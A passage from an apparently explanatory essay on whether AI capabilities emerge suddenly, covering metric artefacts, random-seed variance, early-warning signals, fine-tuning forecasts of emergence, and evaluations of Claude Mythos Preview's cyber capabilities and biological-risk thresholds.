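| 0.99 | 90.4% |

When a test counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 seems to make little progress, and one whose accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.99 seems to acquire a new skill. Scoring each token separately, or recording the probability that the model gives to the right answer, shows that the improvement is gradual.

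The jump in the right-hand column can still be dangerous. A ten-step attack on a computer system succeeds only if every step is correct, so p¹⁰ may be exactly what matters. But this kind of jump is predictable, because someone who measures p = 0.8 and sees it rising can calculate p¹⁰ for p = 0.95.

The choice of metric explains why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, but other jumps remain under continuous metrics. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, Snell and colleagues still saw sudden improvement when they measured probabilities instead of right answers. Zhao and colleagues scored their addition networks by the largest loss on any one token in an answer, which changes continuously as the predictions change, but the networks still fell into two clusters. The Qwen models trained with 10 percent MMLU also fell into two clusters when the researchers measured the loss,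 and the probability of such a pattern arising from a single cluster was below 0.001 in a statistical test.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Conversely, a score can hide a real switch. In the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the skills' frequency of use falls off as a power law, the average loss also follows a power law, even though the network acquires each skill abruptly.

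As an example with invented numbers, suppose the share of cases that need skill number k is proportional to 1/k², and the loss is the share of cases that need a skill the network lacks.

| Skills learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the loss roughly tenfold, so the loss follows a familiar smooth curve. Learning skill 101 lowers the loss by about 1 percent, too little to notice, but a test of that skill alone would go from complete failure to complete success at the same moment.

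The overall loss can therefore be easy to forecast even when particular capabilities are not. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure particular skills, so their scores can jump while the average over everything a model does changes smoothly. Most dangerous tasks probably combine many skills, though, and then the score rises in several smaller steps as the model learns them. The quantization model is also only a hypothesis about a network's internals, and a smooth loss curve is equally consistent with every skill improving gradually.

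### One model, one random seed

A company normally trains one model of a new size, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that its performance depends a lot on chance. In their addition networks, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The share of networks that succeeded and the average score among those networks rose more gradually, except between two and three layers. When they followed single seeds from size to size, with the same data and settings, scores jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose in an almost straight line for others.

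On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as network size increased. Average accuracy among successful networks kept rising, so the drop came from fewer networks succeeding at those sizes.

A forecast should estimate the probability that a training run learns a dangerous capability, as well as the level the capability would reach. If 30 percent of runs at some size would learn it, a single model without it gives little reassurance about the next run, even one with the same size and data. With small models, one can estimate the probability by repeating the training with different seeds. If it is 2 percent, it takes 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the capability at least once, so a handful of runs would usually miss it.

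Nobody can afford hundreds of runs of a frontier model, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to one. Zhao and colleagues replaced only the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen. This introduces much less variation than training from scratch, but it was enough to produce two clusters.

### Signs before a transition

Premise 4 depends on the order of the transition. As a system approaches a second-order transition, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, which physicists call critical slowing down, and its random fluctuations grow. Neither change has to occur near a first-order transition.

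The deep linear networks show the contrast exactly. In this example, a network's weights are all zero because the signal in its data is too weak to outweigh the penalty. The signal strength η then grows while β stays at 0.1, as might happen if a developer added more examples of something rare. The learned solution's total loss falls below that of the all-zero solution at η = 0.1 with two weight matrices and at η = 0.356 with three. The table gives the smallest curvature of the total loss where all the weights are zero.

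| Signal as a share of its threshold | Curvature, two matrices | Curvature, three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.200 |

The time that small weights take to return to zero is proportional to 1/curvature. If training is slightly noisy, the variance of the weights around zero is also proportional to 1/curvature. With two matrices, both quantities grow 50-fold between the first row and the last, which gives a clear warning. With three matrices, neither changes, because the signal affects the loss only through the product of all three weights. That product is negligible when the weights are tiny, so the curvature stays at 2β however strong the signal becomes.

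The network with three matrices allows a different kind of warning. Its learned solution becomes locally stable at η = 0.312, about 12 percent below the threshold of 0.356. Between these values the solution is metastable, so a network pushed far enough towards it would stay there. An experiment that moved the weights could therefore detect the solution, although no measurement at zero would.

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on examples of one task, is such a push. Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 how it can be used for forecasting, although they did not frame it in terms of metastability. They took models of 3, 7 and 13 billion weights from the OpenLLaMA series, including copies saved during training, and ranked them by their loss on ordinary text. On each of four language tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to some value E, the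 point of emergence. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, so that weaker models also scored above chance, and using more fine-tuning examples raised it further.

They described the shift with the formula

E = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The predictions came within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four tests (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). In some cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the computing that emergence required.

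An error of 0.1 nats is not small compared with that lead. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, for example, reducing it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. The method was easier to check than a real forecast would be, because other models had already passed the point of emergence on all four tests. It also requires knowing which capability to look for and having training examples of it.

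A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned something new from the examples, so its success does not prove that a rival solution was already there. One could check by fine-tuning a weak model until it succeeds and then resuming its ordinary training. If the skill lasts, it belongs to a solution that is at least locally stable under the ordinary loss. If the skill fades steadily, it depended on the fine-tuning data.

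### Early-warning studies

More recent studies look for signals inside a network during a single training run. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compares a quantity measured during training with the critical value at which its theory predicts new concepts will form. The researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, for two epochs. They then trained it for ten more, either normally or with part of the method changed.

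Twenty-five batches after a switch to very small batches, the logarithm of the ratio was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in the normal run. The training loss was 6.869 with very small batches and 6.809 in the normal run, a difference within the usual noise. In two cases of gradual change, the ratio diverged from the normal run about eight epochs before the network's accuracy did. In a third case, where the network broke down, the ratio diverged within one batch.

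Those lead times come from one random seed per case and from alarm levels that the researchers chose after seeing the results. A developer also couldn't tell from the signal whether a change was good or bad, since the small batches led to better accuracy and another of the changes led to worse.

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) measures how quickly probability flows between states of the network, in both its losses and its connection weights. This flow is stronger near a critical point, much as fluctuations are near a second-order transition. It also shifted markedly when the network's connectivity changed during training.

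Several groups have proposed warning signs for grokking. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* mentions one from 2026, a measure of how evenly a network's internal values spread over different directions, which crosses about 0.61 before the network generalizes. Verma's own measures of attention add only about 3 percent to training time when computed every ten steps, but it is uncertain whether they can replace measures that require more computation. Across 11 checkpoints, one of Verma's measures had a correlation of 0.46 with an estimate of the learning coefficient, with a 95 percent interval from −0.20 to 0.82.

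These signals are some evidence against premise 4, since internal measurements can change before accuracy does. But they all come from tracking one network through training, and the grokking studies use tasks where researchers already know what the network will learn. A company planning a larger model instead needs a sign in today's finished model of what the next one will do.

### Forecasts and thresholds in practice

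The clearest recent case of a capability ahead of its trend is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered to selected organizations for securing their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). On that trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November.

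Part of that lead may come from tasks with many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one of these simulations, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. A modest gain per step could produce such a result. In a hypothetical 30-step attack, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 96 percent would raise the chance of completing the attack from 4 to 29 percent.

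Model size is another ordinary explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major model release, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the existing trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He considered the renewed ability to increase size a break in itself, and he still thought the model had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity. His account is compatible with smooth change inside the model. None of the evidence about Mythos Preview shows an internal transition, because all of it concerns what the model can do rather than how it does it.

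The case also shows that tests can miss a jump in capability, whatever its cause, if it happens between two checkpoints or above the top of the test's scale. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two companies' models were also close to the maximum already, so those benchmarks understated the gap. Epoch AI could see it clearly only after harder benchmarks appeared.

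Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting known software flaws, but even afterwards it was hard to tell whether the other main skill, finding new ones, had jumped. In April, 21 organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. The increase may partly reflect more searching, for which Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. In curl, heavily checked software on which people had already used AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

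AI companies also set capability thresholds, which are supposed to trigger stronger precautions when a model reaches them. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for biological risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have met the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

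Mowshowitz expects that a model will eventually overcome the weaknesses that now hold it back, and he is not convinced that these tests would catch that step change in advance. If a project needs every stage to be feasible, steady progress on the last weak stage could produce such a change without an abrupt change of mechanism, as in the table for p¹⁰. The remedy in that case is to score each stage separately and state beforehand what score would count as crossing the threshold.

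Separate scores would not help predict a capability that earlier models lack completely, but fine-tuning experiments could. A company could fine-tune each new model on a safe stand-in for the dangerous task and record how many examples it needs to succeed. If that number fell from 10,000 to 1,000 to 100 over three models, the company would have a warning before any model succeeded without fine-tuning. If the number stayed at 10,000 and the next model then succeeded without fine-tuning, that would be much better evidence of an unpredictable jump than a rising benchmark score.
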